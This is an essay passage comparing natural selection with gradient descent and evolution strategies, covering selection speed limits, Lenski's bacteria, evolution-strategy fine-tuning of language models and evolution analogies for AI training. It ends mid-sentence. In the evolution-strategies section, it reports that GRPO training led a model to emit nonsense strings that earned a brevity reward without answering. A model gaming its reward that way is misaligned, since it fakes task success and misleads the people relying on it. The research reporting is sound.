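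The example of the broken chain is convincing, but multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them matters less than Worden suggests. In MacKay's model, survival depends only on how the organisms rank by fitness. If every bad bit reduced fitness by 1%, fitness would be a product, but the same organisms would survive. The model is inaccurate when one fault is fatal, or when a change helps in one genome and harms in another. It is a more reasonable approximation for traits such as height, which thousands of genes influence slightly.

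### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare a population under selection with the same population without it. Chance affects both, so each could end up in many different states. The more selection changes the probabilities of those states, the more information it has accumulated. If it determines one DNA letter completely out of four equally likely ones, for example, it has added two bits. The bound is

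ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

- **D** is the information, in bits, and **ΔD** is the gain in one generation.
- **N** is the number of organisms in the population.
- **k** is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring. It is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents.
- **C** is the cost of selection, which measures how unequal fitness is. For each genotype, multiply its share of the population by its relative fitness and by the base-2 logarithm of that fitness, then add up the results. Relative fitness means fitness divided by the population's average.
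- **⟨ ⟩** means the average over all the states that the population might be in.

C is zero if all individuals are equally fit, and 1 bit if the fitter half leaves all the offspring. In the earlier example, where each of 100 type A bacteria leaves three descendants and each of 900 type B leaves two, C is about 0.013 bits.

The factor kN is the main new element. Selection influences the choice of every parent of every offspring, so there are kN choices in a generation, and each can carry up to C bits. Yudkowsky's post describes one bit per generation as the limit for an entire gene pool, but under the general bound it would be the limit for each choice of a parent.

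A population can rarely use all of this. For the 1,000 bacteria, the bound allows about 13 bits in the first generation. But type A would have had a 10% chance of taking over without any advantage, so making its takeover certain adds only log<sub>2</sub>(10), or 3.3 bits, however many generations it takes. The total is this small because nearly every choice of a parent provides the same information about the same gene.

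Hledík and colleagues explain the earlier limits with an example in which one organism out of 100 carries a better version of a gene and only its offspring survive. Selection then gains 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. This matches the stricter limits of Kimura and Worden, which came from models that left out chance. When selection on each gene is so weak that chance largely decides its fate, the gain can approach N bits per unit of cost, because thousands of genes can change at once even though each contributes very little.

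The bound also applies to information in the body, because selection cannot shape bodies more precisely than it shapes the population's genes. This answers part of Worden's complaint that MacKay had no proper measure of information. The bound doesn't imply that harsher selection is always better, because breeders who select too strictly get a larger immediate response but lose diversity, which reduces the response later. A larger population raises the limit too, but in a computer simulation every additional organism takes computing time.

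### The human lineage since the split from chimpanzees

If the split happened 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, the human lineage could have gained 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. The other limits give very different totals. For the general bound, the table uses Hledík and colleagues' example values: a population of 10,000, two selected parents and a cost of 0.03, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20% in relative fitness.

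| Limit | Rate | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | One substitution per 300 generations | 800 substitutions, or 200 bytes at two bits each |
| Ewens | One substitution per 20 generations | 12,000 substitutions, or 3 kilobytes |
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 bits per generation | About 9 kilobytes |
| Worden, with four offspring per couple | 1 bit per generation | 30 kilobytes |
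| Hledík and colleagues | 600 bits per generation | 18 megabytes |
| MacKay, with a genome of 100 million bits | Up to thousands of bits per generation | All 12.5 megabytes, long before the time is up |

The two largest figures are hypothetical. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that selection ever sustained such a rate in humans, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

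The choice of limit affects how many of the genetic changes in human evolution selection could explain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 35 million single-letter substitutions, roughly half of which arose in the human lineage. With 240,000 bits, at two bits per letter, selection could have fully determined 120,000 letters, or about 0.7% of the human changes. The rest would have to be neutral or nearly neutral. The general bound is too loose to rule out selection on any of them. Most biologists think the great majority were neutral, but their evidence comes from comparing genomes, and a speed limit can't establish it.

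### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to argue that the accumulated achievements of evolution need not exceed what human intelligence can do. Evolution has had billions of years, he reasoned, but copying errors constantly damage what it has built, so there is a ceiling on how much it can keep. His calculation ran as follows:

1. Mammals have a budget of about one bit of selection per generation.
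2. Every harmful mutation eventually costs one death, however mild it is, because a milder one spreads to more organisms before it kills.
3. Copying errors affect about one letter in 100 million per generation, so selection can protect at most about 100 million letters.
4. At two bits a letter, the useful part of the human genome fits into 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky's argument predicted that halving the mutation rate would double the amount of information a population could maintain. He wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted him. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled it.

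A wiki page on the forum LessWrong identifies the mistake. Even if removing a mutation takes a death, the same death can remove many others, because the organisms that die tend to carry more mutations than average. Suppose the members of a population average 10,000 harmful mutations each, with a standard deviation of 100. If the worse half fails to breed, the average falls by about 80. Selection can therefore keep up with about 80 new harmful mutations per offspring in each generation. This depends on sexual reproduction, which keeps producing organisms with unusually many or few mutations. When a commenter switched the simulation to asexual reproduction, the simple proportion that Yudkowsky had expected reappeared.

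Hledík and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. When selection on each gene is strong, the information a population can maintain per unit of selection cost is about 0.69 bits divided by the mutation rate. For mammals this is roughly 70 million bits, close to Yudkowsky's figure. When selection is weak and genes mix freely, the amount can be thousands of times larger. They tested this on a simulated population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes. The genes held 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit each, at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. They have not proved a general limit on how much information a genome can maintain.

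The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that Yudkowsky had made a testable prediction: no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans appear to be a counterexample. According to *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025), small changes tend to reduce fitness in at least 7% of the human genome, or about 210 million letters, which is twice what Yudkowsky's argument allows.

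Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure in an addendum but still thought that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution. He may be right, though nobody has measured the total for any species. The rate does not hold as a general limit on sexual populations. His broader claim, that people can design things that selection would take ages to find or would never find, does not depend on the calculation.

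### When every site affects every other

These limits all concern how fast selection can use beneficial mutations, but a population may also run out of them. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with a standard model of a population that starts with a random genome of 5 million DNA letters. Mutations occur one at a time, and only those that raise fitness spread to the whole population.

If each letter affects fitness independently, about three-quarters of the letters, or 3.75 million, are wrong at the start, and evolution continues until it has corrected them all. If changing any letter instead alters the effect of every other letter, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations.

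The number 17 is the natural logarithm of 3 × 5,000,000 − 1, rounded up. A genome of 5 million letters has 15 million neighbours that differ from it by one letter. Because all the letters interact, each neighbour's fitness is effectively an independent random draw. Each move to a better neighbour typically shrinks the share of possible genomes that are better still by a factor of about 2.7. After about 17 moves, that share is around 1 in 15 million, so there is probably no better neighbour left. By then only about one letter in 300,000 has changed.

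Selection now acts against any change at any site in this genome, although it never shaped most of the sites. Counting the sites that selection protects would therefore give 10 million bits, when selection has contributed very few. Counting the 7% of the human genome may likewise overstate selection's contribution, but Yudkowsky's bound still fails because it was a limit on the number of protected letters.

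Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on their genotype-phenotype map. Worden's objection to MacKay is strongest near the second, where faster selection would only bring the population to a standstill sooner.

### Measured rates in Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known test of long-term adaptation in February 1988. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain and fed them a small amount of glucose. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The team also freezes samples regularly, so it can revive ancestors and let them compete with their descendants.

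Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that after 50,000 generations the bacteria multiplied about 1.7 times as fast as their ancestor. More than half of this improvement came in the first 10,000 generations. Later progress was slower, but the curve that best fit the data had no upper limit.

Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues sequenced genomes from one of the populations in 2009 and found 45 mutations after 20,000 generations, most of them probably beneficial. That is about one every 440 generations, which is close to Haldane's figure, though probably by coincidence. These bacteria don't mix their genes, so beneficial mutations in different cells compete with one another, and a population spends much of its time waiting for a good one to arise.

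The population was also gaining information slowly. A genome of 4.6 million letters has about 14 million possible single-letter substitutions, so it takes about 24 bits to specify one. Even at 24 bits for each of the 45 mutations, the total is about 1,100 bits, or one bit in nearly 20 generations. But a genome of similar size would get stuck after about 17 mutations if every site affected every other, and this population went well beyond that because the genes of *E. coli* interact far less.

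Twenty thousand generations took the bacteria about eight years, and would take humans half a million years. Even at the bacteria's pace, a new ability can take a long time to evolve. The flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it after about 31,000 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then went back to the frozen samples. They found no citrate users among more than 8 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced the ability again several times, so an earlier mutation had evidently made it more likely to evolve.

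The long wait was partly due to the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for growth on citrate by giving *E. coli* long periods with little else to eat, and citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations.

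## Gradient descent compared with mutation and selection

Lenski's bacteria spent much of their time waiting for useful mutations, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful change at every step. Still, under some simplifying assumptions, a population that mutates at random and keeps the better variants moves, on average, in the direction that gradient descent would take.

### Why selection follows the slope on average

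The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut derived this result from a very simple model of natural selection. In the model, a genome is a list of numbers, like the weights of a neural network, and a fixed score measures how well each genome suits its environment. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises most steeply. (Training a network usually means going down an error rather than up a score, but the mathematics is the same.)

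1. A parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant. The mutation is tiny, and all directions are equally likely.
2. Only one of the two has lasting descendants. The mutant's chance of being that one rises with its advantage in score over the copy.
3. The difference between the scores is approximately the slope times the length of the mutation times the cosine of its angle to the gradient. Mutants that lie uphill therefore win more often than mutants that lie downhill.
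4. For every mutation that leans to the left of the gradient, a mirror image that leans to the right is equally likely and equally good. The sideways movements cancel out on average, and only the uphill movement remains.

Suppose the score rises to the north, and a mutant is equally likely to lie one step north, south, east or west of its parent. A northern mutant beats an unmutated copy of the parent 60% of the time, a southern one 40%, and an eastern or western one 50%. Of the mutants that win, 30% lie to the north, 20% to the south, and 25% each to the east and west. The lineage therefore moves an average of a tenth of a step north each time a mutant wins.

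Sourbut called this process mathematically equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random sample of training examples. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the randomness is different. If every example pushes two weights in the same direction, sampling errors will also move them together, whereas mutations in the model change each weight independently. The step length differs too, because the effective learning rate in Sourbut's model depends on the slope. Sourbut conceded that the proof did not cover the noise but considered both details minor, since many practical versions of gradient descent also adjust their steps. Nostalgebraist replied that people keep inventing new versions because such differences matter.

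Sourbut acknowledged from the start that none of the assumptions is wholly true in nature. Mutations favour some directions over others, which tilts the average step away from the gradient. Environments change, partly because populations change them. Populations also contain many mutations at once, so Sourbut sketched a second model, which assumes that sex or gene transfer mixes the genomes thoroughly and that the mutations are too small to affect one another. Each mutation then either spreads to the whole population or disappears, and the average movement again follows the gradient. But this model rules out a population splitting into species.

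Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the result is hard to avoid. If a process treats all directions alike and can only compare scores at nearby points, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must follow it. This seems right, so the derivation reveals little about how well selection works. The lineage in the example drifts north on average, but any single step is more likely to go in another direction. If it could move in a million independent directions instead of two, nearly all of its movement would be sideways.

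### What a slope costs and what a trial achieves

Gradient descent gets its slopes from backpropagation, a procedure that works from the network's output back to its input. In a network that multiplies its input by a first weight of 2 and then by a second weight of 3, an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is (6 − 5)² = 1, and it rises at a rate of 2 per unit of output. The second weight multiplies the intermediate value 2, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4. The first weight's effect on the output is multiplied by the second weight, 3, so its slope is 2 × 3 = 6. Both calculations start from the same rate and reuse numbers that the network has already computed.

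Because of this reuse, the backward calculation in a large network takes only about twice as much work as producing the output. Producing the output and the slopes for all the weights therefore takes about as much work as producing three outputs, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. Testing a random mutation takes only as much work as producing one output, but it provides information about only one combined change to the weights.

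Suppose, for example, that the error is the sum of the squares of *d* weights. The landscape is then a perfectly round bowl with its lowest point where every weight is zero.

- Each weight behaves like the single weight in the earlier example, where a learning rate of 0.5 reached the best value at once. One step of gradient descent therefore removes the whole error, however large *d* is.
- The best possible step along a random direction removes a share cos²θ of the error, where θ is the angle between that direction and the way to the bottom. For any *d* perpendicular directions, these shares add up to 1. Since no direction is special, the average share is 1/*d*.

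With a million weights, each random trial removes on average a millionth of the remaining error, so about 37% of the error is left after a million trials. This estimate favors random search because it assumes that every step has the ideal length. If a mutant replaces its parent only when it is better, each trial removes on average at most about 0.4/*d* of the remaining error, where *d* is the number of weights. Reaching that limit requires the mutations to shrink at the ideal rate as the search approaches the minimum.

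A larger population helps in a particular way. An evolution strategy can create many variants, score them all, and move the parent by an average of their mutations in which better scores count for more. The sideways parts of the mutations then partly cancel. With *N* variants, the best step along this average removes a share of about *N*/(*N* + *d* − 1). For a million weights, this gives the following:

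| Variants per step | Share of the error that one step removes | Steps needed to halve the error | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 693,000 | 693,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 694 | 694,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A large population saves time if enough computers can test the variants simultaneously, but it doesn't save work.

General results on gradient-free optimisation are consistent with the example. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny showed in 2017 that, on bowl-shaped problems, random search usually needs at most about *d* times as many steps as gradient methods. John Duchi and colleagues had proved in 2015 that methods that can only compare pairs of scores cannot, in general, avoid this dependence on *d*.

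But *d* is the number of directions that affect the error, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. If the error depends on only 100 of the million weights, or on 100 combinations of them, the best step along a random direction removes 1/100 of the error on average. Random search may therefore be quite practical in a space with a billion directions if only a few of them affect the error, though it is hopeless if they all do.

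### Evolution strategies on language models

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in evolution strategies by using them to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Running on 1,440 processor cores, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. On the Atari games, it needed three to ten times as much play as a gradient-based method to reach similar scores, but the work was easy to divide among many machines. The networks were small, and most researchers doubted that the method would work with billions of weights.

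Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 give 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each step of training had four parts:

1. The program made 30 variants by adding a little random noise to every weight.
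2. Each variant answered the problems, always choosing its most probable words, so that differences in score came from the weights alone.
3. The program converted each score into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.
4. It moved the parent by the average of the 30 mutations, weighted by these distances.

The rivals were PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which is training by rewards. The researchers searched for the best settings for these methods on each model but used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy. It did better on all seven models, including these four:

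| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven, the evolution strategy gained an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. In most cases it matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many answers.

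PPO and GRPO didn't have the advantage here that gradient descent has in the bowl example, so this result doesn't refute that example. A Countdown answer is either right or wrong, so the score has no slope that backpropagation could calculate. PPO and GRPO instead sample many answers at random and use backpropagation to make the better ones more probable, which means their estimate of the right direction is also noisy. The experiment therefore compares trial and error on answers with trial and error on weights.

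Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Training with GRPO sometimes led the model to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned the reward without answering the question. Training with the evolution strategy never did. They suggest that this is because the evolution strategy rewards whole neighbourhoods of weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting fails when the program adds noise to the weights.

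Training from scratch is a harder test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it feasible with EGGROLL, which builds each mutation of a layer from two narrow matrices of random numbers. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. This made training over a hundred times faster for large models with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the method adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance.

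Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model with whole-number weights. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while holding the amount of text per step constant. A population of two did much worse than larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a comparison model trained by backpropagation, but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is rough, because the two models had different architectures and the backpropagation run used a basic version of gradient descent. Both scores are poor, since large language models get below one bit per byte on ordinary text. Still, the result fits the theory that selection can train a network from scratch but needs far more compute than backpropagation.

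EGGROLL did better with models that gradient descent had already pretrained. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. Twelve hours of training on 32 GPUs raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition. On another competition, its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%. GRPO needed too much memory to train the 14-billion-weight model. EGGROLL normally tests each mutation both forwards and in reverse, but Kaya and Hashemi have since improved the method so that one test is enough. In the same training time, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and never did significantly worse.

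### Why thirty variants can be enough

If a model with 7 billion weights behaved like the round bowl, a step with 30 variants would remove about four billionths of the error. In practice a step removes far more, mainly because of pretraining.

Gan and Isola (2026) showed this without gradual search in *Neural Thickets*. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to each, tested each copy once, and combined the answers of the best 50 by vote. With 2,000 copies, a 7-billion-weight model reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs. The share of random changes that improved a task rose steadily with model size. The method achieved almost nothing with models that had no pretraining, and it failed to improve a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion weights.

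Some of the improvement was only in formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's gain came from putting answers in the format the marking program accepted, and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. A change that helped with one task also tended to harm others. Even so, the experiment suggests that gradient descent can make a network more evolvable in Wagner and Altenberg's sense, because random variants of a large pretrained model are useful much more often than random variants of an untrained one.

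An abundance of good variants is only part of the explanation. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to teach a 7-billion-weight model to solve small Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, some of the 30 variants were better than their parent. Later, almost all of them were worse, yet the parent kept improving. The original evolution strategy, which the engineer Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, kept the better of a parent and its one offspring. It would have stopped improving at this point, and so would a population in which the unmutated type outcompetes every mutant.

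This is because a mutation affects the score in two ways. The slope raises or lowers the score, depending on the mutation's direction. The curvature lowers it for almost every mutation, by an amount that grows with the square of the mutation's length. In a space with billions of dimensions, random mutations have almost the same length, so the curvature lowers every variant's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score still show which mutations point uphill.

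Averaging then produces a much shorter step. At the experiment's settings, each mutation is about 84 long and the averaged step about 7.6, which reduces the curvature penalty by a factor of 120. Suppose the slope adds 1 point to an uphill variant's score and subtracts 1 from a downhill variant's, while the curvature subtracts 10 from both. The uphill variant scores 9 points less than its parent, and the downhill variant 11 less. The averaged step gains up to 0.5 points from the slope and loses less than 0.1 to the curvature, so the parent improves.

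Most of this step still goes in irrelevant directions. In the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, its sideways part is √((*d* − 1)/*N*) times as long as its uphill part. With 7 billion weights (*d*) and 30 variants (*N*), that is about 15,000 times. This random movement does little damage because most directions hardly affect the model's performance. Once the population is large enough to make the sideways part harmless, adding variants brings no further gain. In this experiment, that happened at about 30 variants.

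Smaller mutations produced more variants that were better than the parent, but they slowed training because the differences between variants were so small that irregularities in the scores obscured them. Moving only towards the best of the 30 variants worked, but not as well as averaging all of them.

Fewer than thirty variants can also be enough. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with populations of two, using rewards that recorded only whether an answer was right. To do this, they had to stop rescaling the scores by their standard deviation. With two variants, rescaling always turns the better score into +1 and the worse into −1, even if they differ by a single lucky answer. They don't think two variants are always enough, but they show that a small population can fail because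 of how the program processes its scores.

The sideways movement may do some harm in the long run. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lose earlier abilities when an evolution strategy tunes them. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found that their model's behaviour stayed closer to the original than that of a model trained with GRPO to a similar reward. But their evidence came from training for short answers, whereas the later study used several datasets and looked for damage as training continued.

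### Functions that can be learned but cannot evolve

The bowl example concerns speed. Leslie Valiant's formal theory of evolvability concerns which abilities mutation and selection can produce at all with a feasible amount of effort. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out its definitions, which in slightly simplified form are as follows:

- An organism meets conditions that consist of *n* yes-or-no facts, and responds to each condition with +1 or −1. An ideal function gives the best response to every condition.
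- **Performance** is the average of the actual response times the ideal one. An organism that responds correctly to 90 conditions out of 100 has a performance of 0.8, and one that guesses has a performance of about 0.
- In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and each variant meets a limited sample of conditions.
- If any variants are clearly better than the parent, one of them becomes the next parent at random. Otherwise, the next parent is a random variant that is about as good as the current one.
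- A class of functions is **evolvable** if this process gets as close as desired to any ideal function in the class, with high probability, and if the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy required.

The last condition allows the effort to grow like *n*³, for example, but not like 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a restricted kind of learner can learn it. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the theorem. The learner never sees individual examples with their correct answers. It can only propose a function and receive an estimate of how well that function agrees with the correct answers on average, which is the same information that performance provides to selection. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence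 still holds when the ideal function gradually changes.

Parity is the standard example of a function that can't evolve under this definition. In a version with 50 switches, only some of them matter, and the right response is +1 if an even number of those are on and −1 if the number is odd. All settings of the switches are equally likely. If a guess about which switches matter is wrong about just one, it agrees with the truth exactly half the time, so its performance is zero, the same as if it were wrong about all 50. Guesses that aren't parities don't help much either. For any function, the squares of its correlations with all the possible parities add up to 1, so at most 100 of the roughly one quadrillion parities can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it.

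Parity is easy for a learner that can examine individual examples. Each example gives an equation about which switches matter, and slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. The problem resembles the needle in a haystack in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, except that learning by blind guessing would not help here, because the learner has to combine the examples.

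Gradient descent can fall on either side of this divide, depending on how precisely the computer calculates the slopes, as *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves. It can always imitate learners that work from averages over the examples, including the restricted learners in Feldman's theorem. If the slopes are precise enough for the number of examples in each step, it can also imitate any efficient learner that works from individual examples, so it can learn parity. If they are too imprecise, stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a learner that works from averages, and it cannot learn parity.

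The positive result has little practical significance, because it requires a network specially built to carry out the other learner's procedure. Ordinary networks usually fail on large parity problems because the average slope is almost the same whichever switches matter, which is much the same reason that selection fails. The negative result about evolution also depends on how the theory measures performance. Under some other measures, as Feldman notes in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), evolution becomes as powerful as a learner that can ask for any average over the examples, although that learner would also fail on parity.

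The theory also leaves out gradient descent's most important practical advantage, its speed. A method that takes a million times as long because it has a million weights still counts as feasible, since the effort grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Selection could therefore be able, in Valiant's sense, to produce almost everything that ordinary gradient descent produces and still be far too slow to replace it.

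### Where selection keeps an advantage

Backpropagation requires a slope, and some useful systems don't have one. The units of a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, as brain cells do, so a small change in a weight usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the output abruptly. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to such networks. Sarkar and colleagues' small language model poses a similar problem because its weights are whole numbers. Gradient methods have to replace the jumps in these systems with a smooth approximation, while an evolution strategy only needs a score.

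Sometimes the network has gradients, but the goal is awkward to express with them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how well two separate outputs fit together: the model's answer to a question and its statement about whether it knows the answer. Another such goal is to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. Sarkar and colleagues showed that EGGROLL can train for this directly, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares the two approaches by how many problems a model solves this way.

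Selection can also change things that have no gradient, such as the number of layers in a network or a line in a computer program. A network can't gain 0.01 of a layer, so the effect of such a small change can't be measured. Gradient descent can still train the weights of each design while selection chooses between designs.

Selection also has an advantage when many machines work in parallel. Machines that share a training run by backpropagation have to combine their slopes, which for a 7-billion-weight model means 7 billion numbers from each machine. With an evolution strategy, each machine can send a single score, and the others can recreate its mutation if they know the seed, the number that started its random number generator. Gan and Isola's method needs even less communication, because its machines need to report their scores only once. Sending less data can let selection finish sooner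 even when it requires more computing in total.

Finally, a population can explore several regions at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may stop at a minor peak. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* (Hartl, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a landscape with two peaks that took turns sinking into pits. A standard evolution strategy with 256 candidates mostly stayed near one peak. In the researchers' own method, a neural network learned from earlier generations what good candidates looked like and generated new ones. This population found the higher peak each time. A population therefore doesn't automatically explore several regions. The test also had only two dimensions, so it is weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

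Evolution can even produce something like gradient descent. In *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, Shen (2025) hypothesized that genes evolved to make brains approximate the slopes that efficient learning requires. Shen's program evolved formulas for changing a neural network's weights and used them in place of the slopes from backpropagation. The surviving formulas closely approximated the true slopes. Testing each formula was slow, but once selection had produced a good one, every network that used it could learn quickly.

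## Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

Whether AI development is faster than evolution depends on which part of it corresponds to evolution. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human beings, while developers train a language model in a few months. These periods are comparable if training corresponds to the whole of evolution. But training might instead correspond to one person's childhood, in which case the counterpart of evolution is the work of the engineers who invented the learning algorithm.

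### Training as evolution and use as a lifetime

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, starts from how training a model differs from teaching a person. People learn from an explanation or a few examples, but fine-tuning takes a large dataset. A model needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Its training ends before anyone uses it, and training it on a new skill can ruin an old one.

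Buckman argues that these differences disappear if training corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Like training, evolution was slow, drew on a vast amount of ancestral experience and lost old abilities, such as breathing underwater (one reader's example). A model in use can pick up a skill from a few examples, as a person can. On this mapping, a three-month training run corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so training is about a billion times faster.

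Buckman also notes, as a reason for doubt, that large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit into less than 0.8 gigabytes. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. One reader replied that the essential part of a model is probably much smaller, and that the rest is there because densely connected layers are easy to train. That may be right, but more than 99% of GPT-3 would have to be dispensable for the essential part to fit in the genome. A model at the start of a session can also do far more than a newborn baby.

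*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), by the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, uses the same mapping to respond to an argument against Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn universal grammar. Some researchers think language models refute the theory because the models learn grammar from examples alone. This doesn't follow if training corresponds to evolution, because the training may have produced the equivalent of what children are born with.

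However, they define evolution as blind variation and selection in populations across generations, and a training run doesn't fit that definition because it changes one model and calculates each change instead of trying changes blindly. They treat all the possible settings of the weights as the population, but possible settings don't leave descendants. Training may play the role of evolution by supplying the abilities a model starts with, but it isn't natural selection. Selection follows the gradient on average, as Buckman also mentions, but that doesn't make training a form of natural selection.

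### Training as a lifetime, with engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares a person with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code engineers wrote, learning during life corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained program. Engineers take the place of evolution.

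CuriousApe11 pointed out that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules. This is one argument for this mapping, because people choose all three in machine learning, and gradient descent is one of the learning rules they choose.

Byrnes also argues from history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed flying machines over many generations. Similarly, people invented every well-known learning algorithm directly. Byrnes thinks they had good reason to, because automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, but a single test can occupy a large computer for weeks. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second can try a million classifiers on one image each in 17 minutes.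 Trying a million learning algorithms for a week each, one after another, would take about 19,000 years.

Byrnes answered the objection that machines have learned to learn by saying that research on this mostly adjusts a few settings in algorithms that people designed. In-context learning is a harder case, because gradient descent produced it and nobody wrote its rules. In an update, Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. He expected that a generally intelligent machine would have to keep updating itself as it worked, and compared a system that didn't to an amnesiac.

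That expectation looks weaker now that models with frozen weights can solve very difficult mathematics problems. An automated search produced their inner workings, which people struggle to understand. This is much closer to the evolutionary picture than Byrnes expected. The remark about amnesia has held up better, since frozen models still need external notes to remember anything between sessions.

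On Byrnes's mapping, a training run corresponds to about twenty years of human learning, so a three-month run is about 80 times faster. The engineers correspond to evolution. They have worked on machine learning since about 1950, which makes them roughly four million times faster than natural selection was at developing nervous systems, although they relied on brains that natural selection had already produced.

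The choice between Buckman's mapping and Byrnes's depends partly on how much of human ability is inborn, because evolution resembles training more closely if more skill comes from the genome. In CuriousApe11's thread, Byrnes says that evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm, and contrasts this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker that learning during life plays a smaller role.

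### Learning that is lost at death

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that no part of AI development closely corresponds to evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in what AI systems can do. People who expect one often point out that humans changed little for a very long time and then built a civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards.

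Pope explains the human jump by what happens to learning at death. In most animals, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, and almost all of that learning is lost. Only a slight change in the mix of genes remains. Human culture got around this by passing some of the learning on, and Pope estimates the effect as follows:

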